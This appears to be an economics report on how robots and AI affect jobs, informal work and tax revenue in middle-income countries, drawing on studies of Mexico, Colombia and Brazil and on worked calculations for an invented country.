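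The size of this estimate depends heavily on the method. Faber's 2019 draft of *Robots and reshoring* put the loss at 3.5 points and about 2 million jobs, more than seven times the final figure. Other researchers disagree about whether Mexico lost jobs at all. In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) found that one more American robot per thousand workers cut growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%, but found no effect on overall wage employment. Ripani, in *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean*, reports that American robots reduced employment and wages in Colombia and Brazil but that employment in Mexico increased.

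Colombia offers a cleaner test of how American robots affect workers abroad, because it had only 124 industrial robots of its own in 2016. In *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (2021), Kugler and co-authors used social security records for 2011 to 2016 and measured exposure as American robots per thousand workers in a sector, multiplied by the sector's share of local jobs. A one-unit increase lowered a worker's chance of formal employment by 0.16 percentage points and wages by about 2%. Losses were larger in places that had exported more to the United States. But the researchers found no significant effect on local labour markets as a whole. They suggest this is because the affected industries employ few people and other firms may have gained from cheaper American inputs.

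Newer results for Colombia show lower earnings but no loss of employment. In *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025) followed 2.9 million formal workers from 2009 to 2016. Working in an industry with high exposure to US robots (the 85th percentile) rather than low exposure (the 15th) reduced total earnings by 1.4%, but did not reduce the number of years with earnings. Exports to the United States fell mainly in the primary sector, which includes farming and mining, and this fits poorly with the idea of factories moving back to the United States.

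Studies of how automation in richer countries affects trade with poorer ones find more favourable results. *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers, 2020) uses trade data by country and industry to estimate that a 10% increase in robot density in rich countries raises imports from less developed countries by 6.1%, mostly because firms buy more parts and components. *Automation, trade and multinational activity* (Stapleton and Webb, 2020) finds that, among Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, those using robots imported more from lower-income countries and opened more affiliates there.

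### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly about what to count. Bastos and colleagues also found that exports from robot-using countries to poorer ones rose by 11.8%, nearly twice as much as imports from them. Poorer countries sold more to rich ones, but their trade balance worsened. A researcher who looks only at rich countries' imports will see poorer countries' sales grow but miss any job losses in factories that compete with the extra exports.

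The kind of goods a firm exports also matters. *North-South Trade* (Baur, Flach and colleagues, 2023) matched the export records of Latin American firms to robot adoption in the countries they sold to. A firm's exports fell when the buying country adopted robots in the firm's own industry, but rose when the robots were in industries further along the supply chain, which needed more inputs as they grew. Baur and colleagues think the net effect on exporters is positive. On this account, a Mexican plant that assembles finished goods could close while a nearby supplier of parts hired more people.

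Which country automates also matters. Faber notes that the gain in imports that Bastos and colleagues found disappears when they look only at the United States, the largest buyer of Mexican and Colombian exports. According to Baur and colleagues, the Spanish gains came largely from firms that had not previously bought from lower-income countries. American manufacturers had used Mexican assembly plants since the 1960s, so they may have had more production to move back to the United States.

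Finally, the studies define job loss differently. Faber's census data cover wage jobs, while the Colombian data cover only workers with social security contributions. When someone disappears from the Colombian records, researchers can't tell whether she is unemployed, has stopped looking for work or is selling food on the street. Both approaches compare places or industries, so they can miss gains that spread across a country, such as lower prices. American robots probably hurt particular workers in Mexico and Colombia, but the studies provide only weak evidence of large national job losses.

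### When labour-saving technology makes a country poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe a way in which AI could leave a whole country worse off. It works through the terms of trade, the amount of imports a country gets for each unit of its exports. In their basic model a developing country owns no capital. Its workers make labour-intensive goods, and the country trades these for consumer goods from rich countries. World output is

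Y = K^α L^(1−α)

where K is the world's capital, L is its labour and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. With k = K/L, the wage is (1 − α)k^α. This is also the developing country's terms of trade, because labour is all it has to sell.

A labour-saving innovation raises α because machines take over some tasks. Output grows, but labour's share of it shrinks. Korinek and Stiglitz choose units so that firms adopt the innovation once k is above 1. They show that a small increase in α lowers the wage if k is below e^(1/(1−α)), about 4.2 when α is 0.3. The table gives the effect of raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 at two levels of capital.

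| | k = 2 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, before | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Output per worker, after | 1.32 | 2.05 |
| Wage, before | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| Wage, after | 0.79 | 1.23 |
| Change in wage | −8.1% | +2.5% |

When k is 2, the world gets 7% richer while the developing country gets 8% poorer. Exports that take 1,000 years of work to produce now buy 792 units of consumer goods, down from 862. The gains go to owners of capital in other countries, whom the developing country's government can't tax. When k is 6, machines are so plentiful that the extra output outweighs labour's smaller share, so workers suffer most when the technology is only just worth adopting.

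Owning some capital reduces a country's loss. When k is 2, a country is worse off only if it owns less than about 44% of the world's average capital per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed enough to be among the countries that gain from AI.

The result assumes that markets are competitive, workers can't move to richer countries and nobody compensates the losers across borders. The formula also fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1. This measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If machines could replace workers completely, extra capital would push wages down however productive it was. The model also assumes full employment, so the whole loss shows up in wages. With a minimum wage or rigid contracts, part of the loss would come as lost jobs instead.

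The loss may also be temporary. Higher returns attract investment, and if capital and labour are the only inputs, wages eventually end up higher than before. Wages may not recover if the gains go to skilled workers or to the owners of scarce land or minerals. Even where they do recover, building up the capital would take longer than the two years over which the invented country loses its jobs.

### Speed, workers and the payroll base

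The effect of falling world prices probably carries over to AI. If AI halves the price of answering a customer's email, a Filipino outsourcing firm has to match that price whether or not it uses AI. Robots also created work in poorer countries, because automated factories bought more parts from them. That offsetting gain could be smaller with AI, because an American insurer that automates its claims desk has no obvious reason to buy more from the Philippines.

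The moderate shock would remove jobs much faster than Mexico lost them. If Mexico lost 270,000 jobs between 2000 and 2015, that was 18,000 a year in a country with a working-age population of about 62 million. The moderate shock would remove a million a year, more than fifty times as many, in a country only slightly larger. Faber's earlier estimate of 2 million jobs lost in Mexico would still be only about 133,000 a year. At Mexico's pace, much of the adjustment can happen as workers retire and firms don't replace them. Robots also spread slowly because firms have to buy and install them, and Faber cites an estimate that integration adds 40% to 150% to the purchase price. A software company can offer a new AI model to all its customers on the same day, though they may still take years to reorganise around it.

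Factory job losses fell mainly on people with little education, while AI threatens better-educated office workers. Office workers have more savings on average and may find it easier to retrain, but their losses could spread more widely. In Colombia, workers who moved to another firm in the same industry did not earn less, and those who changed industry or city lost the most. AI can do clerical work in every industry, so a displaced clerk might find other employers cutting the same job.

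Earlier factory losses have also left governments less able to insure people. According to the Center for Global Development, manufacturing built the payroll base that pays for contributory social insurance. Rodrik reports that informal work grew in Latin America as manufacturing shrank. If the average fall he reports, 11.7 points, applied to the invented country, it would have about 5.3 million fewer factory workers than a similar country before 1960. If half of them would otherwise have held formal jobs at $9,000 a year, the insurance system would be missing 2.6 million contributors, more than the moderate shock removes. It would also be missing about $24 billion in wages that would have added to the $180 billion formal workers earn now.

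With fewer factories, contributions depend more on banks, offices, outsourcing firms and the government, which employ many of the workers AI could replace. If a shock put many office workers out of work, fewer factory workers would be left to keep paying contributions.

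## Where displaced workers go when informal work is the fallback

Few people who lose formal jobs in middle-income countries can afford to go without work, and anyone who does an hour of informal work a week counts as employed. Job losses therefore tend to lower earnings and increase informal work, while the unemployment rate hardly changes.

Suppose all 2 million people laid off in the invented country's moderate shock find informal work at the usual $3,600 a year. Employment stays at 45 million, so the unemployment rate doesn't change. But each worker loses 60% of their pay, a combined loss of $10.8 billion a year, or 1.8% of GDP. In the severe shock, the loss is $54 billion, or 9% of GDP, and the informal share of jobs rises from 56% to 78%. Even if a fifth of the 2 million found no work at all, unemployment would rise by less than one percentage point. The number of people paying social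 security contributions would be a much better warning sign, since it would fall by 10% in the moderate shock and by half in the severe one.

These calculations assume that laid-off workers move into informal jobs quickly and that their arrival doesn't lower informal pay. Economists have examined both assumptions in models and in data from Brazil.

### A model of cheaper AI with an informal sector

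Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, model a typical Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal, using quarterly time steps. Formal firms make goods the country can export, using machinery, formal workers and imported AI. Informal firms use only labour and sell only within the country. A single household, representing the whole population, does all the work, owns all the firms and buys both kinds of goods.

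Formal output is

Y = K^0.4 Z^0.6

where K is machinery and Z is a mix of AI (M) and formal labour (L):

Z = [0.1 M^ρ + 0.9 L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Montes-Rojas and colleagues compare two values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers. At 1.5, firms can readily replace workers with AI, and at 0.8, they mostly need both. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use 1.5% more AI per worker in the first case and 0.8% more in the second. AI's share of what firms spend on AI and labour together therefore rises in the first case and falls in the second.

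Informal output is Lᵢ^0.65, where Lᵢ is informal labour. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra worker adds less than the one before, just as doubling the number of food stalls on a street doesn't double the lunches sold. With 10% more workers, output rises only about 6.4%.

Workers move freely between the two sectors until an hour's work pays the same in both:

W = p × 0.65 × Lᵢ^(−0.35)

W is the wage and p is the price of informal goods relative to formal ones. If formal firms offered less, people would switch to informal work until competition pushed pay there down to the same level. This condition lets the informal sector absorb shocks. It also rules out involuntary unemployment in the model, so the model can't be evidence that unemployment would stay low.

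### What a 1% fall in the price of AI does

The table shows how far each outcome departs from its starting level, summed over 20 quarters and multiplied by a thousand. The signs and relative sizes are more informative than the numbers themselves, which are tiny because the price change is small. The ranges come from varying the informal exponent between 0.55 and 0.75.

| | σ = 1.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
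| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

In a model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, cheaper AI lowers formal firms' costs, so they produce more. When AI complements workers, formal firms hire, and informal work grows too because people have more to spend. When AI can replace workers, formal employment falls slightly, but wages still rise because richer households buy more informal services, which pushes up the price of those services and the wage. Formal employment falls only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers, is above about 1.35, or about 1.88 if customers switch easily between formal and informal goods.

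Montes-Rojas and colleagues describe the loss of formal jobs as displaced workers moving into informal work. Their equations imply something different. The wage that formal firms are willing to pay is

W = 0.54 K^0.4 Z^(0.6−ρ) L^(ρ−1)

Cheaper AI raises Z, and a higher Z raises the wage firms will pay for a given number of workers as long as ρ is below 0.6 (σ below 2.5). At a σ of 1.5, cheaper AI therefore makes formal firms want more workers. Formal employment still falls because informal services pay better than before and draw workers away. The table is consistent with this explanation. Informal employment rises about five times as much as formal employment falls, so people leaving formal jobs account for only about a fifth of the increase. The rest is extra work that higher pay encourages.

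The informal sector in the model therefore grows because its customers are richer. After mass layoffs it would grow because laid-off workers had nowhere else to go, and many of its customers would be poorer. The rise in wages in the model gives little reason to expect wages to rise after mass layoffs. With the amount of machinery fixed, the model would produce such layoffs only if σ were above 2.5, and the highest value the researchers tried was 2.

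In the simulation, AI gets 1% cheaper, then its price gradually rises, reversing about half the fall within seven quarters. Because the solution method is a linear approximation, a price fall 50 times as large would have exactly 50 times the effect. The simulation therefore can't be used to find a point at which informal work stops absorbing people.

### Equal wages, one household and no government

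In this model, both sectors pay the same, so a clerk who becomes a street vendor takes no pay cut. But in *Earnings Inequality and Dynamics in the Presence of Informality*, Engbom, Gonzaga and colleagues found a significant earnings penalty for informal work in Brazil between 1985 and 2018. In the invented country, moving 2 million people from $9,000 jobs to $3,600 jobs lowers average earnings from $6,000 to $5,760, even if pay within each sector stays the same. Wages in both sectors would have to rise by about 4% to restore the average.

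Because the model has only one household, it adds a clerk's pay cut to a shareholder's higher dividends and doesn't show who loses. Montes-Rojas and colleagues estimate that the household as a whole gains the equivalent of 0.04% of its consumption when σ is 1.5 and 0.52% when it is 0.8, and they warn that these figures can't show which workers gain. In their breakdown by source of income, informal labour income reduces welfare when σ is 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that informal employment and wages both rise. They suggest that the next version include two kinds of household, one that can save and borrow and one that spends whatever it earns.

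The model has no government, so it leaves out the taxes lost and benefits claimed when a worker leaves a formal job. It also has no minimum wage, so nothing limits how far formal firms could cut pay to keep workers.

The largest uncertainty is the value of σ. Nobody has estimated it for AI and labour in Latin America, and Montes-Rojas and colleagues infer a range of 0.8 to 1.6 indirectly from studies of which jobs are exposed. Garg and colleagues offer some support for the upper end. In every country they studied, tasks where technology would only replace labour outnumbered tasks where it would only help the worker, and in low- and middle-income countries most tasks that depend on AI were of the first kind. But classifying tasks this way doesn't measure the elasticity or capture how much more firms would sell at lower prices. Montes-Rojas and colleagues also compare their simulation with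 estimates based on a study of software and local labour markets in Latin America. On the table's scale, those estimates imply a fall in formal employment of 0.2 to 0.5, at least twice the simulated 0.1.

### Brazil after the tariff cuts

Brazil's experience in the 1990s tests the model's assumption that workers move smoothly into informal jobs. Between 1990 and 1995 the government cut the average import tariff from 30.5% to 12.8%, ending nearly a century of heavy protection. Tariffs on clothing and rubber fell by more than 30 percentage points, while farming and mining had little protection to begin with.

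Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, used this unevenness to compare regions. They calculated each region's tariff cut as an average across its industries, weighted by each industry's share of the region's workers. They then followed individuals from 1986 to 2010 through the records that employers file on every formal job, and used censuses to see what people without formal jobs were doing. The results below compare two regions whose tariff cuts differ by 10 percentage points, roughly the gap between a hard-hit region and one the reform barely affected.

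Workers who started in farm, mine or factory jobs in the hard-hit region spent 9.9 fewer months in formal work between 1990 and 2010, compared with an average of 125 months for all such workers. Their formal earnings over the period were lower by 1.8 times their annual earnings before the cuts. This overstates their total loss because the records don't include informal earnings.

Workers outside the industries that lost protection also lost formal work. Those who had started in shops, construction and other services lost 5.7 months of it, mainly because they could no longer move into factory jobs. Hardly anyone moved to a better-off region.

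In Brazil, regional earnings losses from trade liberalization grew over time, although such losses are usually expected to fade as people move or retrain. In *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017) found that the effect after 20 years was three times the effect after 10. They attribute this to firms gradually investing elsewhere instead of replacing worn-out equipment in the hard-hit regions, and to the remaining businesses becoming less productive as the local economy shrank.

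Census data show that by 2000, the share of working-age people with no job had risen by 3.0 percentage points more in the hard-hit region. The informal share had also risen more there, by a somewhat smaller margin. By 2010 the difference in joblessness had disappeared, but the informal share had risen by 5.3 points more there. The earlier increase in informal work was mostly among employees without a signed work card, the document that gives Brazilian workers their legal rights, while the later one was mostly self-employment.

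Many people thus seem to have spent years without work before settling for an informal job. That counts against the instant movement between sectors in the model and qualifies the idea that unemployment never rises. A government watching Brazil's unemployment rate would still have missed much of the damage. The rate leaves out people who have given up looking, whom Dix-Carneiro and Kovak count as jobless, and by 2010 it would have made the hard-hit regions look as if they had recovered.

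In 2000, informal workers' pay was about 4.3% lower in the hard-hit region, as one would expect when more people compete for the same customers. By 2010 the difference was small and statistically insignificant, although even more people were working informally. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak suggest that shoppers switched to cheaper goods from informal sellers as local incomes fell, but they had no regional spending data to test this.

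The study is a limited guide to the effects of AI for two reasons. Like the robot studies, it compares regions, so it misses effects common to the whole country. Also, hard-hit regions in Brazil could still sell to places that were doing better, whereas AI could cut office jobs in every large city at the same time, leaving fewer such places. The loss of formal work was large for people who had finished high school as well as for those who hadn't, and this finding does carry over to office workers.

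### How many newcomers informal work can take

How much newcomers could earn depends on how much more informal work customers would buy. The table gives two cases for yearly pay per informal worker in the invented country if everyone laid off moves into informal work. In the first, informal sellers keep their prices and sell everything extra they produce, but each additional worker adds less output, following the exponent of 0.65 above. In the second, customers spend the same $90 billion on informal work as before.

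| | Before | Moderate shock | Severe shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal workers | 25 million | 27 million | 35 million |
| Pay if prices hold | $3,600 | $3,500 | $3,200 |
| Pay if total spending holds | $3,600 | $3,330 | $2,570 |

If total spending on informal services stays the same, everything newcomers earn comes out of existing informal workers' income. The country would then lose the full $90 billion in formal wages, and in the severe shock the original 25 million informal workers would lose 29% of their income, even though AI replaced none of them. The losses may be larger still, because laid-off office workers would have less to spend on informal services.

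Averages also understate crowding in particular trades. A laid-off bank clerk can't easily become a plumber or a farmer, but she can drive for a ride-hailing app, sell food or tutor children, and so can thousands of her former colleagues in the same city. The informal work closest to her old job, such as freelance bookkeeping, translation or data entry, is exposed to the same technology that replaced her.

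Most of the evidence that informal work cushions a shock concerns people with less education. *Informality, heterogeneity, and the business cycle* presents a model in which informal jobs reduce unemployment during downturns mainly for low-skilled workers and leave them better off despite the lower pay. In Brazil, too, informal earnings had recovered by 2010 only among the less skilled.

Office workers may therefore respond differently. Those with savings or a working spouse can hold out longer for another office job, and they count as unemployed while they look. An AI shock might raise measured unemployment more in its first year than a factory closure would, particularly among urban graduates. The rate could then fall as savings ran out and people gave up the search, and a government might mistake that for a recovery.

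### Buffer or trap

Economists disagree about what informal firms are, and the answer affects how long displaced workers would stay in them. La Porta and Shleifer argue that informal firms are a separate kind of business, run by less educated managers, and seldom become formal. If they are right, a clerk who moves into informal work joins a business that will probably never offer her a formal contract, and the skills from her old job go to waste.

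The economist Hernando de Soto sees informality as a way for businesses to survive excessive regulation. Newer data give this view some support. According to *Labor Market Regulation and Informality*, the productivity of formal and informal firms overlaps, which wouldn't happen if they were entirely separate kinds of business. The same work reports that 40% of informal employees in Brazil and 56% in Mexico work off the books for formal firms.

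Gabriel Ulyssea's research on Brazil falls between the two. He treats informality as two decisions, whether to register the firm and how many of its workers to register, and finds that unregistered firms differ from registered ones in more than the taxes they avoid. After an AI shock, some office workers might end up doing similar work for a similar employer, without a contract or social security. They would be easier to bring back into formal jobs than street vendors, since their employers are already registered.

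Ulyssea, Dix-Carneiro, Goldberg and a fourth co-author also estimate what would happen to Brazil without an informal sector in *Trade and Informality in the Presence of Labor Market Frictions and Regulations* (2021). In their model, firms choose whether to be formal. Informal firms avoid taxes and the minimum wage but are more likely to be detected as they grow. Abolishing informality raises unemployment from 18.3% to 32.6%, because many small firms can't afford the minimum wage and close.

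The researchers then simulate a 3% fall in productivity. With an informal sector, informal work expands and unemployment doesn't rise. When the government suppresses informality, unemployment rises. But real income falls most in percentage terms when the government leaves informality alone, because workers shift towards the least productive firms. The researchers conclude that informality is a buffer against unemployment but not against lost welfare.

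The result on unemployment is more robust than the one on welfare. In a 2019 draft, the same team found that abolishing informality would raise welfare by about 42%. In 2021, using a revised model, they found that it would lower real income by about 21%. The published version, *Trade and Domestic Distortions* (2026), keeps the finding that informality limits unemployment and reports that it can worsen income losses in a downturn. The 2019 and 2021 versions compare economies after they have fully adjusted, so they can't show how workers would fare in the first two years of a shock.

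The Brazilian evidence fits both views, at different times. Informal work kept displaced workers out of long-term joblessness, though this took years, and many of them still worked informally two decades later.

Strict enforcement of labour law can make informal work a weaker fallback. In *Enforcement of Labour Regulation and the Labour Market Effects of Trade*, Ponczek and Ulyssea (2022) compared regions with stricter and looser enforcement after Brazil's tariff cuts. Those with stricter enforcement had less informal work afterwards, but they lost more jobs overall and more formal plants, and low-skill workers bore the effects. In an earlier version (2018), regions with weak enforcement had no overall loss of employment. Formal plants may have survived there partly by moving some staff off the books.

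One study summarised by VoxDev, a website on development research, found that a year after firms were inspected, their formal employment was 11% lower than at similar firms. Some informal workers got contracts, but more of them also became unemployed. Formal layoffs would reduce a government's tax revenue and give it a reason to send out more inspectors, just when informal workers would have the fewest other jobs to go to.

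## What job losses would do to tax revenue

When an office worker in a middle-income country moves from a payroll job to informal work, the government usually stops collecting income tax and social security contributions from her, though it still collects some tax when she shops. Estimates of how AI job losses would affect revenue have to rely on arithmetic and simulations. There is better evidence on how quickly a government can raise more tax, because several have done so recently.

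### Where the money comes from

Middle-income countries collect about half their tax revenue from taxes on purchases. The largest is VAT, which firms charge on their sales, subtracting the VAT they paid to suppliers from what they owe the government. Governments also levy excises on goods such as fuel, alcohol and tobacco, and duties on imports. The rest of their tax revenue comes mainly from taxes on company profits and personal income, and from social security contributions.

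The table's regional figures come from the OECD's *Revenue Statistics in Latin America and the Caribbean 2026* and *Revenue Statistics in Asia and the Pacific 2026*. They are for 2024, except the OECD's own tax shares, which are for 2023.

| | Latin America and Caribbean | Asia-Pacific | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue (% of GDP) | 21.7 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Taxes on goods and services (% of tax) | 49.2 | 50 | 31.2 |
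| VAT alone (% of tax) | 28.9 | 26.7 | 20.5 |
| Company income tax (% of tax) | 17.4 | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Personal income tax (% of tax) | 9.6 | 18.2 | 23.7 |
| Social security contributions (% of tax) | 15.9 | 8.4 | 25.5 |

Personal income tax and social security contributions come mostly from wages. Together they provide about a quarter of government revenue in Latin America and Asia-Pacific, or roughly 5% of GDP, compared with about half of revenue and 17% of GDP in the OECD. A typical middle-income government therefore has less wage tax to lose than a rich one, but it also has less other revenue to fall back on.

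These averages count every country equally, so the Pacific island of Niue has the same weight as China, and the Asia-Pacific group includes Japan and Australia. Individual countries differ a great deal. Contributions provide 30.0% of tax revenue in Viet Nam and 15.2% in the Philippines (OECD, *Tax revenue trends in Asia and the Pacific*, 2026), although the two countries collect similar amounts of total tax, at 17.2% and 18.1% of GDP (Ratri, *OECD: Indonesia's Tax Ratio Remains Third Lowest in Asia-Pacific*, 2026). Contributions are therefore worth about 5.2% of GDP in Viet Nam and 2.8% in the Philippines, so losing the same share of formal wages would cost Viet Nam nearly twice as much in contributions, relative to GDP.

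Outsourcing firms pay little VAT themselves, because governments normally refund VAT on exports. Most of the tax the Philippines gets from a call centre comes from the agents' wages and spending.

### Why the tax office depends on employers

*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2012) explains that in advanced economies, most tax reaches the government through third parties such as employers, banks and pension funds. An employer withholds tax and reports each salary, so the tax office can check what the worker declares. Enforcement is weak where there is no third-party reporting.

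Employers and workers could agree to report a lower salary and split the tax they save. Kleven and colleagues modelled why large firms rarely manage this. In a firm with many employees and accurate business records, any employee can expose the false accounts. Suppose each has a 2% chance of doing so, perhaps after a quarrel with the boss. The chance that nobody does is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, in a firm of 10 people, 13% in a firm of 100, and close to zero in a firm of 500. In the 2009 version of their model, firms in poor countries are small, and tax rates are low because taxes are hard to enforce. As firms grow, the government can tax more.

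*Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System* (Jensen 2022) found the same link between employers and tax in data on 100 countries, with long histories for the United States and Mexico. In poor countries, only people near the top of the income distribution earn more than the exemption threshold, the income below which people owe no income tax. They are also the people most likely to be employees. As a country develops, employees become common further down the distribution, and the threshold moves down with them. Governments seem to extend income tax to people whose income employers can report.

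Mass layoffs could reverse this process. If many clerks became self-employed, the tax office would lose track of people it had only recently started to tax. The countries Jensen studied mostly gained employees, so his data can't show how fast the tax base would shrink.

A comparison from Pakistan gives an idea of how much income would no longer be reported to the government. The economist Mazhar Waseem used changes in the income tax threshold to estimate that low- and middle-income self-employed taxpayers hid at least 70% of their income, while low-income employees hid about 1%, according to the OECD's *Taxing Informal and Hard-to-Tax Sectors* (2026).

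AI could also weaken third-party reporting in firms that do well. A company that replaces 450 of its 500 staff with AI has fewer people who could expose false accounts. The tax office would have to rely more on records of the company's bank payments and supplier invoices.

### What each lost formal job costs

Total tax revenue is the sum, over all taxes, of rate times base times compliance:

R = t₁B₁c₁ + t₂B₂c₂ + …

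Here t is the legal rate of a tax, B is the income or spending it legally applies to, and c is the share of the tax due that the government collects. The effective rate is t times c. When someone loses a formal job and turns to informal work, B falls because she earns less, and c falls because nobody reports her earnings.

In the invented country, the effective tax rate is 15% on formal wages, counting both income tax and contributions, and 8% on spending. People pay no income tax or contributions on informal earnings. Suppose everyone spends all their after-tax income.

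| Per worker, per year | Formal job | Informal work |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $9,000 | $3,600 |
| Income tax and contributions | $1,350 | $0 |
| Tax on spending | $612 | $288 |
| Total tax | $1,962 | $288 |

The government loses $1,674 a year for each displaced worker, or 85% of the tax the worker used to pay. The moderate shock displaces 2 million workers and reduces tax revenue by about $3.3 billion a year, which is 0.56% of GDP and 3.1% of tax revenue. The severe shock reduces it by $16.7 billion, or 2.8% of GDP and 15.5% of tax revenue.

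These rates fit the regional averages reasonably well. A 15% rate on $180 billion of formal wages raises $27 billion, a quarter of the country's revenue, as in the table. If households spend 60% of GDP, an 8% rate on that spending raises $29 billion, about what VAT alone would bring in.

Taxes on goods and services provide about half of revenue in middle-income countries but account for only a fifth of the loss here, because the displaced worker still buys food and clothes while paying no wage taxes.

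Three changes to the assumptions would make the loss bigger:

- If customers spend no more on informal work than before, households lose the full $18 billion or $90 billion in formal wages, and the government loses $3.9 billion or $19.6 billion.
- If excises and other taxes on goods raise the effective rate on spending from 8% to 15%, the moderate shock also costs about $3.9 billion.
- If shops and landlords earn less because their customers are poorer, the government loses some company tax as well. The calculation leaves this out.

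### Whether company tax makes up the loss

Firms that replace workers with AI save on wages, and the government can tax any of those savings that become profit. In the moderate shock, firms save $18 billion a year. If all of that became profit, the government would collect $3.6 billion at an effective company tax rate of 20%, slightly more than it lost.

Tax revenue would stay the same if 93% of the saved wages became taxable profit at home. It would fall if foreign AI suppliers charged more than about 7% of the wages their systems replace. The table shows the effect on revenue, in billions of dollars a year, for several ways of dividing the saved wages.

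| Where the saved wages go | New tax, moderate shock | Net change, moderate shock | Net change, severe shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable profit at home | 3.6 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Half taxable profit at home, half to foreign AI suppliers | 1.8 | −1.5 | −7.7 |
| Lower prices for customers at home, who spend the difference | 1.4 | −1.9 | −9.5 |
| Foreign AI suppliers or foreign clients | 0 | −3.3 | −16.7 |

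The first row leaves out what the owners do with their profit. If they spent all $14.4 billion left after company tax in the country, the government would collect about $1.2 billion more. But owners tend to be rich, and they probably save much of it or spend it abroad.

The last row is closest to what would happen in outsourcing. If AI pushes down the world price of answering a customer's email, the foreign client keeps the saving. If the client cancels the contract and automates the work in its own country, the outsourcing firm's profit disappears too, and company tax revenue falls instead of rising. The last row also assumes that the government doesn't tax the imported AI service, though proposals to tax AI use would do so.

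Governments have become better at finding income that their residents hide abroad. The OECD's *Further advances on tax transparency brought Asian countries EUR 1.6 billion* (2026) attributes that extra revenue, collected in 2025, to information sharing between tax authorities and related voluntary disclosure schemes. The total for all of Asia is less than the invented country alone would lose in the moderate shock. Sharing information also doesn't give a government the right to tax the profits of an AI company based in another country.

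Even where profits stay in the country, the tax on them may arrive late. Firms in Indonesia pay estimated company tax monthly and file a final return by the end of the following April (Basri, Felix and colleagues, 2021, *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates*). If a firm bases its estimates on last year's profit, the government could lose the wage taxes within weeks of a layoff but wait more than a year for the full company tax.

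### What simulations of rich countries leave out

The available simulations of AI's effect on tax revenue mostly describe rich countries. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated an average OECD country under six scenarios in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a paper for the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the gains from AI. Over ten years, total tax revenue was roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and 15% lower in the least favourable. The fall reached 28% when the cost of supporting displaced workers was also subtracted. The researchers say these results are not predictions.

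In one simulation, income moves from wages to profits, which most OECD countries tax less heavily than wages. Some of the profits go to companies based abroad, and some of the gains reach consumers as cheaper or free services that are not taxed. The same could happen in middle-income countries, but the amounts would differ because their tax mix is different.

If the same shock cut taxable wages by 20% and taxable spending by 5%, revenue would fall by about 11% with the OECD's tax mix and about 8% with Latin America's. The fall is smaller in Latin America because wage taxes make up less of its revenue and VAT holds up as long as people keep spending. Lower prices also reduce revenue less where a government relies on VAT, because a household that saves $100 on cheaper services and spends it on something else still pays tax on the $100.

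VAT raises nothing from profits that leave the country, because the people who receive them spend them elsewhere. Company tax also makes up a larger share of government revenue in middle-income regions (17% to 20%) than in the OECD (12%), so their revenue depends more on whether profits stay.

Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found that US federal revenue was highly vulnerable. Higher company profits did not make up for the lost taxes on labour unless the government raised company tax rates significantly. The first row of the invented country's table is more favourable because the country loses only about 19 cents of tax for each dollar of formal wages lost. A 20% tax on profit can cover that, but it couldn't cover the loss in a country that taxed wages at 35%.

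ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, is less worried (ITIF, 2026). In its model, economic growth would keep total tax revenue from falling below the previous year's level unless labour's share of US income dropped from 57% to about 52% in a single year. That share has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

Growth would help the invented country in the same way. To keep total revenue from falling in cash terms over the two years of the shock, all other revenue would have to grow by about 1.6% a year in the moderate case and 8.8% in the severe one. The first is easy for most middle-income countries, where GDP and prices usually rise faster than that, but the second would take a boom. ITIF also sets a low bar, because teachers' pay and the price of medicines rise with the economy too, so a government whose revenue stays flat for two years has to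 cut something. The slow historical decline in labour's share is also weak evidence about a scenario in which firms shed jobs much faster than they have before.

### How much more tax a government could raise within two years

Parliaments can change tax rates and exemptions quickly, and revenue responds within a year. In 2024 Sri Lanka raised its standard VAT rate from 15% to 18% and removed many exemptions, and VAT revenue rose by 1.8% of GDP, according to the OECD's Asian data. Fiji's VAT revenue rose by 1.9% of GDP, partly because it raised VAT on several goods from 9% to 15%. Brazil's total tax revenue rose by 2.0% of GDP after reforms to taxes on goods, services and companies, according to the OECD's *Tax reforms boosted revenues in Latin America and the Caribbean in 2024* (2026).

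A VAT reform the size of Sri Lanka's would raise three times the revenue the invented country loses in the moderate shock, and about two-thirds of what it loses in the severe one. This comparison overstates what the government could raise, because Sri Lanka raised VAT while its economy was recovering from the 2022 debt default. Raising VAT while millions of people are losing their jobs would reduce their spending further and shift more of it to sellers who don't pay tax.

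Bachas, Gadenne and Jensen (2023), in *Informality, Consumption Taxes and Redistribution*, found that VAT doesn't fall most heavily on the poor in poorer countries. This counters the usual objection to VAT, which is that the poor bear more of the burden because they spend more of their income. They used spending diaries from about 400,000 households in 32 countries, which recorded the kind of shop where people bought each item. They assumed that supermarkets and other modern stores hand over VAT and that market stalls and corner shops don't. In Mexico, only 9.5% of traditional shops reported paying VAT, which supports this assumption.

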